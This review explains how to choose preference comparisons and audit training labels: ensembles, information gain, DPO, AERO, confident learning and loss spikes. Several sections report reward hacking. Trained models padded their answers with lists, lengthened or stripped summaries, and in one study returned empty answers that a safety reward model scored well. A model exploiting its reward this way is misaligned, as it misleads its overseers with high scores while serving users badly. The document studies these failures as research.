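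1. Choose past episodes that the current policy would be likely to repeat. The method adds up the log probabilities that the policy now gives to the actions in each episode, and samples only from episodes with above-average totals.
2. Cut these episodes into clips and pair them. Discard any pair for which all the reward models prefer the same clip, and rank the others by the gap between the highest and lowest predictions.
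3. Group pairs whose predicted rewards differ in similar ways, and ask about one pair from each group.

The first step is meant to avoid questions about situations the agent no longer visits. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using the situations it does visit, so better reward estimates elsewhere do little good. The second step saves labels by skipping questions on which the models agree, but people then never see a pair on which all the models make the same mistake. That is reasonable when the aim is to train an agent with few labels, but it makes the method poorly suited to finding out what the reward model has got wrong. The third step removes near-duplicates from a batch.

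Feng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking and running tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. They compared it with PEBBLE, a widely used method that also learns from comparisons, and with four methods built on PEBBLE. Their method performed best on most tasks. On a running task it did slightly worse than QPA, which also favours clips relevant to the current policy. On a door-opening task all the methods ended at a similar level, but theirs needed only about 2,760 comparisons, while the others used almost all the comparisons they were allowed.

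The rival methods differ from this one in more than how they choose pairs, so these results don't measure its advantage over choosing pairs at random or by disagreement alone. Feng and colleagues got better evidence by removing one step of their method at a time. Performance fell whichever step they removed, which suggests that uncertainty helps but isn't enough by itself.

Most of these experiments again used a program to answer the comparisons. *B-Pref*, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in 2021, makes such programs more realistic by giving them human-like faults. With five types of faulty teacher, the method still beat nearly all its rivals, though it fell a little behind QPA when the teacher sometimes gave wrong answers. In a small trial, a real person made 150 comparisons for each method. With this method, a four-legged robot learned to stand and wave a hind leg in all ten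 evaluations, while with PEBBLE it could hardly stand up. The difference is large, but the trial involved only one person and one task.

Feng and colleagues also argue that simulated teachers make entropy look better than it is. In earlier tests, entropy performed about as well as disagreement. But entropy favours pairs that the reward model expects to be close to a tie. A simulated teacher can compare two nearly equal totals instantly, while a person may find the choice hard and answer almost at random.

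### Better estimates of uncertainty

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, September 2026) compared random choice and information gain using five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty. The paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, trains one network instead of a whole ensemble. It first trains this network on eight labelled pairs and records how the weights change. From these changes it finds 200 main directions in which the weights can move, and it keeps a probability distribution over positions along those directions. After each new answer, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm. It can then draw 100 reward models from the distribution and use their predictions to calculate the information gain for each candidate pair.

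The tests covered 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen with a robot hand and navigating a maze. Each method chose 60 pairs from a pool of 150,000, and a program answered them, getting about 5–15% wrong. Zhou and Biyik measured how well the reward model predicted answers to 3,000 other pairs as it learned, and summarised each run by the area under this learning curve. The table gives the average increase in this area from using information gain instead of random choice, over 12 runs per task. The p-value is the probability of an increase at least that large if the method of choosing pairs made no difference.

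| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Gain over random choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five reward models | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve fitted around one trained network) | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (one network with random parts switched off) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

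The ensemble gained most from choosing its questions rather than asking random ones, but PreferenceEKF with information gain still beat the ensemble with information gain by 0.05. Since PreferenceEKF gained only 0.01 from choosing its questions, these averages imply that it would have beaten the ensemble with information gain by about 0.04 even if its own questions had been random. In this test, using a better method to learn from the answers helped more than choosing better questions.

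The selection rule also made a difference. When Zhou and Biyik used disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, the two strongest methods did no better than with random pairs. Disagreement did especially badly with PreferenceEKF on one pen-twirling task and one maze. Information gain was the best rule overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. The margin of 0.05 over the ensemble doesn't measure an advantage over plain disagreement, because both methods in that comparison used information gain.

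Choosing pairs by information gain rather than at random added about 2 minutes to a PreferenceEKF run of about 10 minutes. For the method that samples the last layer's weights, choosing pairs added about three and a half hours to a nine-and-a-half-hour run.

The gains in prediction did not clearly produce better agents. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the reward models learned from chosen pairs, all the methods performed similarly, matching or falling slightly below policies trained on the true reward. They also repeated the reward-learning test with comparisons from many different people. No method predicted these answers well, and choosing the pairs did not beat random selection for any method. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the people wanted different things, which a model of a single person's preferences can't represent.

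## Preference labels for language models: disagreement, entropy and random choice

Developers also train language models on comparisons. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a person or a program picks the better of two, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. A selection rule can choose the prompts, the pair of answers to compare, or both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, adds a third option, choosing which annotators to ask.

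The comparisons can train a reward model, as they did for games and robots, or they can train the language model directly. The usual direct method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model, and this gives every answer an implicit reward:

β log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

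Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives to answer y for prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to the same answer, and β is a constant. An answer that training has made more likely has a high implicit reward. A developer using DPO can therefore compute uncertainty and predicted preferences without training a separate reward model.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several ways to use such signals. Active Preference Learning combines the entropy of the model's answers with the certainty of its implicit preferences. BAL-PM combines reducible uncertainty with variety among the prompts, and Active Preference Optimization picks the prompts with the most uncertain comparisons. The best method may also depend on how many labels are available. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), one sampling method did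 best when labels were scarce, and a different one beat random pairs when labels were almost unlimited.

Most of these experiments get their labels from a reward model or an AI judge instead of people. This is cheap and makes large comparisons possible. But, like the simulated teachers in the robot tests, a reward model may make rules that favour close calls look better than they are. The trained model can also learn to exploit faults in the reward model or judge.

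### The 2022 test on human labels

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, took 92,858 comparisons that people had already made between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and hid the answers. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the answer to one of them, up to a total of 4,096 answers. The reward model had 417 million parameters.

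They tested three rules against random choice. Uncertainty sampling chose the comparison whose predicted preference was closest to 50%. Another rule chose the comparison with the highest variance across an ensemble, much like the rule Christiano and colleagues used for video clips. Thompson sampling picked one member of the ensemble at random and chose the item it scored highest. Over five runs, no rule was significantly better than random choice.

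Gleave and Irving thought uncertainty sampling failed because human judgements of summaries are noisy, and much noisier for some pairs than others. Even a model of this size trained on the full dataset agreed with the human labels only about 62% of the time. A prediction near 50% often means that people disagree about the summaries, and more labels won't change that. Ensemble variance is supposed to avoid this problem by measuring only the uncertainty that more labels could reduce.

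To check whether an ensemble's variance tracks its error, they trained a model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and compared each ensemble's variance with its actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with 3 members and never exceeded 0.36, even with 42 members. At 0.36, variance explains only about 13% of the variation in error.

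Such a weak signal could still help someone find the reward model's mistakes. If variance and error were both normally distributed, the item with the highest variance out of 16 would have an error about 0.65 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.77 for a perfect signal. But selecting items with larger errors evidently wasn't enough to make the reward model learn faster.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar. All of them started as copies of one pretrained language model and differed only in a new random final layer and in the comparisons they trained on. A reward model needs pretraining to learn from only a few thousand labels, but pretraining may also make disagreement between members a poor guide to which comparisons to label.

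### Mistakes that a whole ensemble shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this suspicion by pretraining five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Versions of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they saw. The researchers then trained each version as a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

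On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. They differed more when one of them picked the best of many answers and the others scored its choice. Models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked the answer scored it higher than models from other runs did. The members of an ensemble built on one pretrained model would therefore tend to agree on answers that they overrate.

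On Reddit summaries, answers chosen by an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models beat those of the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the other reward models' errors.

Even the more varied ensembles rewarded the same exploits. About 8% of answers in the human preference data for a chat assistant were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the researchers rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because including fewer details leaves less room for error. Eisenstein and colleagues found that every member of the ensemble rewarded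 these changes, and they suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that far from the training data all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Ranking answers by disagreement would give these exploits no priority. Random sampling would easily find the lists, because ten random answers from the trained assistant would contain about five lists.

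Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why disagreement misses shared errors. Suppose each of J judges gives an answer its true quality plus a shared error c and an individual error u, all independent of one another. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

The shared error is missing from the second formula. With four judges, this can make the less reliable panel look like the better one:

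| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 1 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Only individual errors | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The second panel disagrees five times as much, but its average is about four times as accurate.

They also prove that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge scores lists one point too high, the scores are the same as if lists really were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as a human check or a maths problem with a known answer, can distinguish the two cases.

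Afrin and Shihab tested a panel of four reward models from three families and estimated that it was worth about 1.5 independent judges. That estimate is probably too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all four models.

### Uncertain prompts and large margins

Four papers from 2026 test selection rules on more recent language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues) and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues) compare selected pairs with random ones. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek) chooses which prompts to send to an outside labeller. The fourth paper, by Afrin and Shihab, reports a small pilot. All four use models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

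| | Models trained | What the rule chooses | Source of the labels | Labels per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Four, 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Prompts, then pairs | Reward models or GPT-5 models | 10,000 |
| Singhal and colleagues | Three, 1 to 8 billion | Prompts for the labeller, then pairs | A reward model | 18,300 to 31,500 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | One, 8 billion | Pairs | An AI judge | Up to 60,000 in the main test |
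| Afrin and Shihab | One, 1.5 billion | Prompts | The average of the ensemble itself | Not given |

Oh and colleagues used a version of Active Preference Learning with two steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt. The rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated by averaging −log π(y | x) over the answers.
2. Among the pairs of answers to those prompts, it keeps the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

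This rule first selects prompts to which the model could give many different answers, then selects pairs of answers where the model clearly prefers one. The second step is the opposite of margin sampling in classification, which selects examples with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes. A label that contradicts the model's clear preference reveals a confident mistake, but most labels may only confirm what the model already predicts.

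The tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with three runs per setting. The main measure was the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six that used a GPT-5 model as the judge. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In one of the GPT-5 combinations, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 85% with random pairs and 66% with selected ones.

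Oh and colleagues also tracked accuracy on standard benchmarks, because training against a weak judge can ruin a model while its win rate rises. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points with random pairs under one judge and 12.4 under another, but its accuracy hardly changed with selected pairs. The average losses come from three runs and have standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, which suggests that accuracy collapsed in one or two runs and held up in the others. Selection didn't always prevent losses. On general instructions, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with either method under one judge, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selected pairs under another judge but gained 1.1 with random ones.

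Reading a few outputs would have revealed one collapse. During training against a reward model for safety, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to zero. The researchers checked 16 answers at a time and found 10 empty ones at step 200 and 16 by step 500. By then the win rate was above 70%. An empty answer is harmless, and the reward model evidently scored it well.

The selection rule was also slow. Choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. The extra time could be worthwhile if people were providing the labels. Gleave and Irving assume a human comparison takes five minutes, so saving one per cycle would more than make up for the added computing time, but the rule didn't reliably save any in these tests.

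### Sending disputed prompts to the labeller

AERO, the method of Singhal and colleagues, doesn't discard the prompts it leaves unselected. It labels them with its own ensemble and saves the outside labeller for prompts on which the ensemble disagrees. For each prompt, the language model writes 20 answers and each of 20 small reward models votes for the best one. The vote entropy is

−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

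where pⱼ is the share of votes for answer j. Suppose a committee of only five reward models judges the 20 answers, and three vote for answer 4, one for answer 9 and one for answer 15. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the other 17 answers contribute nothing:

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95

| Votes from the committee of five | Vote entropy |
|---|---|
| All for one answer | 0 |
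| 4 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 0.95 |
| One each for five answers | 1.61 |

With natural logarithms, the entropy of five votes can't exceed ln 5 = 1.61, however many answers there are. In AERO, with 20 voters, the median entropy was 0.41, about that of a 17–3 split. The vote was unanimous for at least a tenth of prompts.

Vote entropy doesn't measure how much the choice matters. If two of the 20 answers are nearly identical and equally good, the votes may split between them, and the prompt looks as disputed as one where the voters disagree about something important.

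AERO then processes each batch of 128 prompts as follows:

1. A standard statistical method splits the vote entropies into a high group and a low group.
2. For a prompt in the high group, AERO picks one reward model at random and takes its favourite answer. It pairs this with the answer whose comparison has the highest variance across the ensemble, and sends the pair to the outside labeller.
3. For a prompt in the low group, it takes the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident, and uses that prediction as the label.
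4. The language model trains on both kinds of label. The ensemble trains only on the labeller's answers, so it never learns from its own guesses.

Before choosing a pair, AERO discards pairs that seem inherently ambiguous. For each pair, it averages the entropy of the reward models' individual predictions and drops the pair if the average exceeds 0.6 (the maximum for a two-way choice is 0.69). This removes pairs like the coin toss, where every reward model predicts close to even odds, but keeps pairs like "kichwa", where the models make confident but conflicting predictions. Removing the filter changed the results only slightly.

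Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with ordinary online DPO, which labels two random answers to every prompt, and with SEA, an earlier method that also uses 20 answers and an ensemble. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, where a separate AI judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and adjusts for length.

| Model trained | AERO | SEA | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.3% (31,500 labels) | 14.2% (45,300) | 12.9% (64,000) |
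| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.7% (27,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 8.8% (64,000) |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.4% (18,300) | 44.4% (27,300) | 40.5% (38,400) |

AERO scored about the same as SEA or higher, with 30–40% fewer labels. The online DPO figures and the whole bottom row come from single runs. In the main experiment, AERO used about 93 more GPU-hours than online DPO over three runs and about 110,000 fewer labels, or roughly 1,200 fewer labels per extra GPU-hour. People would need about 100 hours to provide 1,200 labels at five minutes each. Nobody has yet shown that AERO works as well with human answers.

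These comparisons don't isolate the effect of vote entropy, because online DPO also differs from AERO in the number of answers and the use of ensemble labels. A better test replaced vote entropy with random routing and kept everything else the same, including the average share of prompts sent to the labeller. AERO had a higher average win rate at every label budget the two versions shared, and it did better overall in all three pairs of runs. The test covered only one model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the reward model that supplied the labels also judged the results. Still, it is good evidence that routing prompts by vote entropy works better than routing them at random.

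Vote entropy might help AERO mainly by keeping unreliable labels out of training. When AERO routes prompts at random, the ensemble has to label many disputed prompts, where its labels are probably least reliable. The comparison with random routing therefore doesn't show that the model learns more from disputed prompts than from random ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train only on the outside labeller's labels, using disputed prompts in one version and random prompts in the other.

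Another experiment suggests that the number of outside labels mattered little. In single runs, sending the most disputed 15% of prompts to the labeller gave a win rate of 66.2% with 10,400 labels, and sending 65% gave 66.8% with 39,800 labels. AERO's automatic threshold used about 27,000 labels and reached 63.8–64.6%, so it used more labels than it needed.

Singhal and colleagues also measured how often the ensemble was wrong when its members agreed. For a separate run of 100 rounds, they had the outside labeller judge all 6,381 pairs that the ensemble had labelled itself after a short warm-up. The two matched on 76.4%, so nearly one in four of the ensemble's labels was wrong by the labeller's standard, even though AERO had picked prompts with little disagreement and then the most confident pair for each. A reviewer who examined only disputed prompts would see none of these errors. A random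 sample of 200 pairs would have been enough to estimate the error rate to within about 6 percentage points.

The ensemble's disagreement may not closely track how much it has left to learn either. Average vote entropy was 0.44 early in training, 0.51 in the middle and 0.49 at the end, which Singhal and colleagues take as a sign that the ensemble stayed diverse. But AERO holds each reward model near its own random starting weights, which may produce the kind of leftover disagreement that Young described. The language model's changing answers could also have kept disagreement up, so these averages don't show why it persisted.

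### Pairs with a large predicted gap

Melikidze and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and chose only which answers to compare. Thirty language models each answered every prompt. An ensemble of reward models sharing one pretrained network predicted a reward for each answer, and the spread of its predictions measured the uncertainty. A rule then picked two of the 30 answers, and an AI judge decided which was better.

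The rule InfoMax picks the pair whose preference is most uncertain. DeltaUCB instead picks the pair with the largest gap that the ensemble considers plausible, using the top of one answer's range and the bottom of the other's. Suppose the ensemble makes these predictions:

| Answer | Predicted reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 0.0 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
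| D | 1.4 | 0.4 to 2.4 |

InfoMax picks C and D, since the probability that C is better could be anywhere from 13% to 89%. DeltaUCB picks A and B, where the corresponding range is 93% to 97%. The judge's verdict on A and B will rarely be surprising, but it gives the language model a clear example of a good answer and a bad one. A third rule, DRTS, also favours large gaps but adds randomness by sampling from the ensemble's predictions.

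Melikidze and colleagues used each set of pairs to train a language model by DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model. The first column gives the language model's average improvement over four benchmarks, and the second gives the reward model's improvement on a benchmark for reward models. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise.

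| Rule | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large model against a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty produced a worse language model than choosing them at random, and its advantage for the reward model was just under the noise threshold. The large-gap rules beat random choice on both measures. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs these rules chose outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. More than half of DRTS's advantage in the first column comes from AlpacaEval 2.

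The method in the bottom row uses no reward model or judge. It always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. This produced the best language model and by far the worst reward model, so the ranking of selection rules depends on which kind of model the labels are used to train. It also depends on the training method. Random pairs did much better with two alternatives to DPO, though only with large datasets.

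### Whether the results conflict

Oh and colleagues' rule also favoured large gaps, but it failed to beat random choice. Their setup may explain the apparent conflict with the large-gap results. They measured the gap by the model's own implicit reward and compared answers that all came from that model. When one model writes all the answers, there may be few large differences in quality to find. Thirty models of very different sizes produce answers that do differ in quality, and a random pair often misses the largest differences.

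AERO is harder to reconcile with the other studies, where uncertainty rules failed. Perhaps disagreement helps to identify which of the ensemble's own labels not to trust, but is less useful for finding the examples a model would learn most from. AERO uses disagreement for the first purpose, while InfoMax and Gleave and Irving's variance rule use it for the second. This explanation remains a guess, because the studies also differ in the size of their ensembles, in what they trained and in who judged the result.

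### Controls for other explanations

Even a rule that beats random choice may owe its success to something other than disagreement. Disputed prompts could simply be longer or harder than average. Afrin and Shihab set out a series of controls for an experiment that selects prompts by disagreement and then trains with DPO. Each comparison keeps one possible cause the same:

- **Amount of data and computing:** random prompts, with the same number of pairs, generated words and calls to the judges.
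- **Length:** prompts and answers with the same distribution of lengths, in case disagreement mostly picks out long or truncated answers.
- **Difficulty:** prompts with the same initial reward scores, in case any set of hard prompts would work as well.
- **Size of the update:** examples that change the model's weights by the same amount, in case disputed prompts just produce larger training steps.

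A further comparison replaces the ensemble's average score with its lowest, to check whether a more cautious reward would do as well.

Their pilot compared disagreement selection with only the random control. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for three rounds and used 120 test prompts and a held-out judge. Disagreement selection scored higher in all three pairs of runs, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average difference was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the result is consistent with either a useful gain or none.

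The pilot also took its labels from the average of the same ensemble that chose the prompts. If all the judges overrate lists, the labels will be biased towards lists whichever prompts are chosen. AERO used a labeller outside its ensemble, so its labels could at least differ from the ensemble's judgements.

Three pairs of runs are too few for the exact test that Afrin and Shihab used to give a p-value below 0.05. The test compares the observed differences with every possible combination of plus and minus signs. Three differences have only eight combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25, which is what the pilot obtained. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs, and with exactly six, all the differences must have the same sign.

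## Training data: inspecting high-loss examples and loss spikes

The rules in the previous sections are for choosing what people should label next. Developers also have to check the labels they already have, and they can use a model's loss on each item to do this. A high loss is a reason to suspect the label, but an unusual item with a correct label can also have a high loss.

### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

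Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that turns a model's predictions into a list of labels for people to check:

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the fourth, then rotate until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the models give to that class on items carrying its label.
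3. Find the classes whose probability for an item reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them. If it differs from the given label, count the item as a probable mistake.
4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong. Rank the items by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class, and send that many items with the lowest margins to people.

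The first step matters because a large network can memorise wrong labels during training, which brings their loss close to zero. The thresholds correct for models that are more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the average probability is 60% for photographs labelled "fox" and 80% for those labelled "dog". If a photograph labelled "fox" gets 10% for fox and 85% for dog, the method counts it as a probable mistake, with a margin of −75 points. If it gets 25% for fox and 70% for dog, the method doesn't count it, because 70% is below the 80% average for dog. The method also usually leaves out items with nearly equal probabilities for every class, because they reach no threshold.

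Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the item's true class. This accounts for annotators confusing leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but it doesn't account for them presumably making more mistakes on blurred photographs than on clear ones.

### An audit of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used the method to check ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Five paid workers looked at each flagged item. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items as errors, but the share varied widely, as these six datasets show:

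| Dataset | Flagged items checked | Confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2,235 | 26% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 75% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% |

Even when only a small share of the flagged items are errors, the method may find errors far more often than random checking would. If the 15 wrong labels in MNIST were the only ones among its 10,000 digits, random checking would find one error in every 667 digits, and the lift would be 100. Measuring the actual lift requires checking some of the items the method didn't flag.

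Northcutt and colleagues had experts review one random flagged image and one random unflagged image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes (66 classes had no flagged image). The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for the paid workers, and found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Since the method had left 89% of the dataset unflagged, it had missed errors in about 14% of all the images. Together with the 6% already confirmed, this means about 20% of the images had errors.

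The random checks lower the estimate of how well the method works. If the confirmed errors had been the only ones, the error rate among flagged images (54%) would have been about 9 times the overall rate (6%). With an overall rate of 20%, it is 2 to 3 times as high, depending on whether one uses the experts' figure for flagged images or the workers'. Someone who checked 200 images would find roughly 80 to 110 errors if the images were flagged and 40 if they were chosen at random. That is a useful gain, but about 70% of the errors were in images the method did not flag.

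The method is better at finding clear mistakes. More than half of the unflagged images with errors showed both the labelled object and an object from another class. The experts rejected the given label and chose the model's suggestion instead for 17.7% of flagged images and 3.2% of unflagged ones.

Many false alarms were hard items with correct labels, such as a close crop of an antique sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane, labelled as an aeroplane. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the workers confirmed only 54 of 275 flagged labels as errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors confident learning flags in this dataset don't match well with those people recognise.

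High loss may not reveal mistakes that annotators make repeatedly. Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 models on the ImageNet images whose labels had a clear correction, using both the original and corrected labels. The large model NASNet ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some reversal is automatic, because a prediction that matches the wrong label can't also match the right one. But they suggest that larger models also learn the annotators' systematic mistakes. A model that had learned such a mistake would give the wrong label a high probability even on new items, so its loss on them would be low.

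### Loss that more training would remove

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, studied the effect of favouring high-loss items in training. They switched 10% of the labels at random and tracked which items each selection rule chose. The high-loss rule chose far more of the switched labels than random selection did. On CIFAR-10, training with the high-loss rule gave a final accuracy of 28%, compared with 85% for random selection. High loss was therefore better than chance at finding wrong labels, even though it was a very poor way to choose training data.

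The high-loss rule also favours items that aren't mislabelled. In another test, 20 common classes supplied about 80% of the data and 80 rare classes supplied the rest. The rule chose more items from the rare classes than random selection did, even though their labels were as good as the others'. Items with no clear answer also keep a high loss, however long the model trains on them. Active learning on visual questions similarly favoured outliers, and selecting by value error in reinforcement learning can favour noise.

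To separate the items a model can still learn from the rest, Mindermann and colleagues subtract the loss of a second model, trained on held-out data:

reducible loss = loss of the current model − loss of the held-out model

The held-out model hasn't seen the item, so its loss shows how well other data of the same kind predict the label. In the following example, the current model is part of the way through training on animal and vehicle photographs, and the losses are in bits:

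| Item | Current model: probability of the label, loss | Held-out model: probability of the label, loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat wrongly labelled "truck" | 1%, 6.64 | 2%, 5.64 | 1.00 |
| A cat seen from behind, labelled "cat" | 2%, 5.64 | 60%, 0.74 | 4.91 |
| An ordinary cat, labelled "cat" | 98%, 0.03 | 95%, 0.07 | −0.04 |

Ranking by loss puts the mislabelled photograph first, whereas ranking by reducible loss starts with the cat seen from behind, because a model can learn to recognise it from other photographs and the current model hasn't done so. The ordinary cat comes last under both rules. Its reducible loss is slightly negative because the held-out model is less sure of the label than the current model is.

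Mindermann and colleagues built this score to choose training data, and it worked well for that. With the same 10% of switched labels on CIFAR-10, it raised the final accuracy to 91%. Clothing-1M is a set of more than a million clothing photographs from the web, many with wrong labels. On that set, training with the score took 18 times fewer steps than random selection to reach the same accuracy, averaged over several models. The held-out model could be small and need little compute. Its accuracy on Clothing-1M was 62%, while the best model trained using it reached 72%.

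Held-out loss alone is better than reducible loss for finding wrong labels, because the subtraction in reducible loss pushes them down the list. In the table, held-out loss ranks the cat labelled "truck" first, at 5.64 bits, well ahead of the other two items. Confident learning is similar, since it also relies on models that haven't seen the label. Reducible loss is suited to finding what the current model could have learned from the data but hasn't.

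Neither score distinguishes wrongly labelled items from rare items with correct labels. If the held-out data contain few examples of some kind of item, the held-out model predicts those items badly, so their reducible loss is low and they look like noise. Mindermann and colleagues warn that their rule might neglect minority groups for this reason. The version of the score that uses less compute is also a rough approximation. In a test on handwritten digits, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.51 with that of a version that uses much more compute. Mindermann and colleagues measured training speed and the kinds of items selected, so their experiments don't show how many faults a human reviewer would find with either score.

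### When every token is a label

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so each token in their training text serves as a label. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of language models with up to 375 billion parameters, applies the idea of label noise to such text. If a document contains "2+2=5", the 5 is one wrong label surrounded by correct ones. About 10 trillion of the training tokens came from other models, and the developers didn't check most of the solutions and programs among them. They reasoned that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, which a filter would throw away. They did remove defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as truncated text and endless loops.

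A wrong token is hard to find from a document's average loss. If a document has 2,000 tokens with an average loss of 1 bit, one wrong token with a loss of 10 bits raises the average by less than 0.005 bits. Ranking documents by their highest token loss would bring up the wrong token, but also every unexpected name and number. Confident learning doesn't carry over easily to next-token prediction, because it assumes each item has one true class, while a sentence can usually continue in many acceptable ways.

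Developers watch the average loss of a batch, the text that the model processes before each update. The batches for the largest K2-Horizon model held about 33.5 million tokens, or roughly 4,100 sequences of 8,000 tokens. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the average loss. *K2-Horizon* follows *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an earlier model, in flagging a spike when the loss exceeds its recent median by more than five times the typical fluctuation.

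A loss spike points to one batch out of hundreds of thousands, and *TokenSmith* (2025) describes a tool that extracts the batch for any given step. The batch is worth reading only if its text caused the spike.

### PaLM and OLMo 2

PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google described in 2022, had about 20 loss spikes during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), its developers went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had come with it. This worked. The spikes also did not recur when the developers trained on the same batches from different checkpoints, so the state of the model mattered as well as the data. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that problematic examples alone can't explain the spikes.

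The OLMo 2 developers did find a problem when they read the batches. Many sequences repeated a short run of tokens over and over (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). The developers removed every document in which a run of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times, and made the training program ignore any such sequences that remained. In a comparison with and without this second safeguard, it clearly reduced spikes in the gradient, the signal that determines each update, but didn't eliminate them.

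The repeated text didn't reliably cause spikes. The same sequence could produce a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or in one ordering of the data but not after a reshuffle. Such sequences also appeared in batches without spikes. A reviewer therefore needs to compare the batches that spiked with some ordinary ones, because a defect that is common throughout the data will appear in both.

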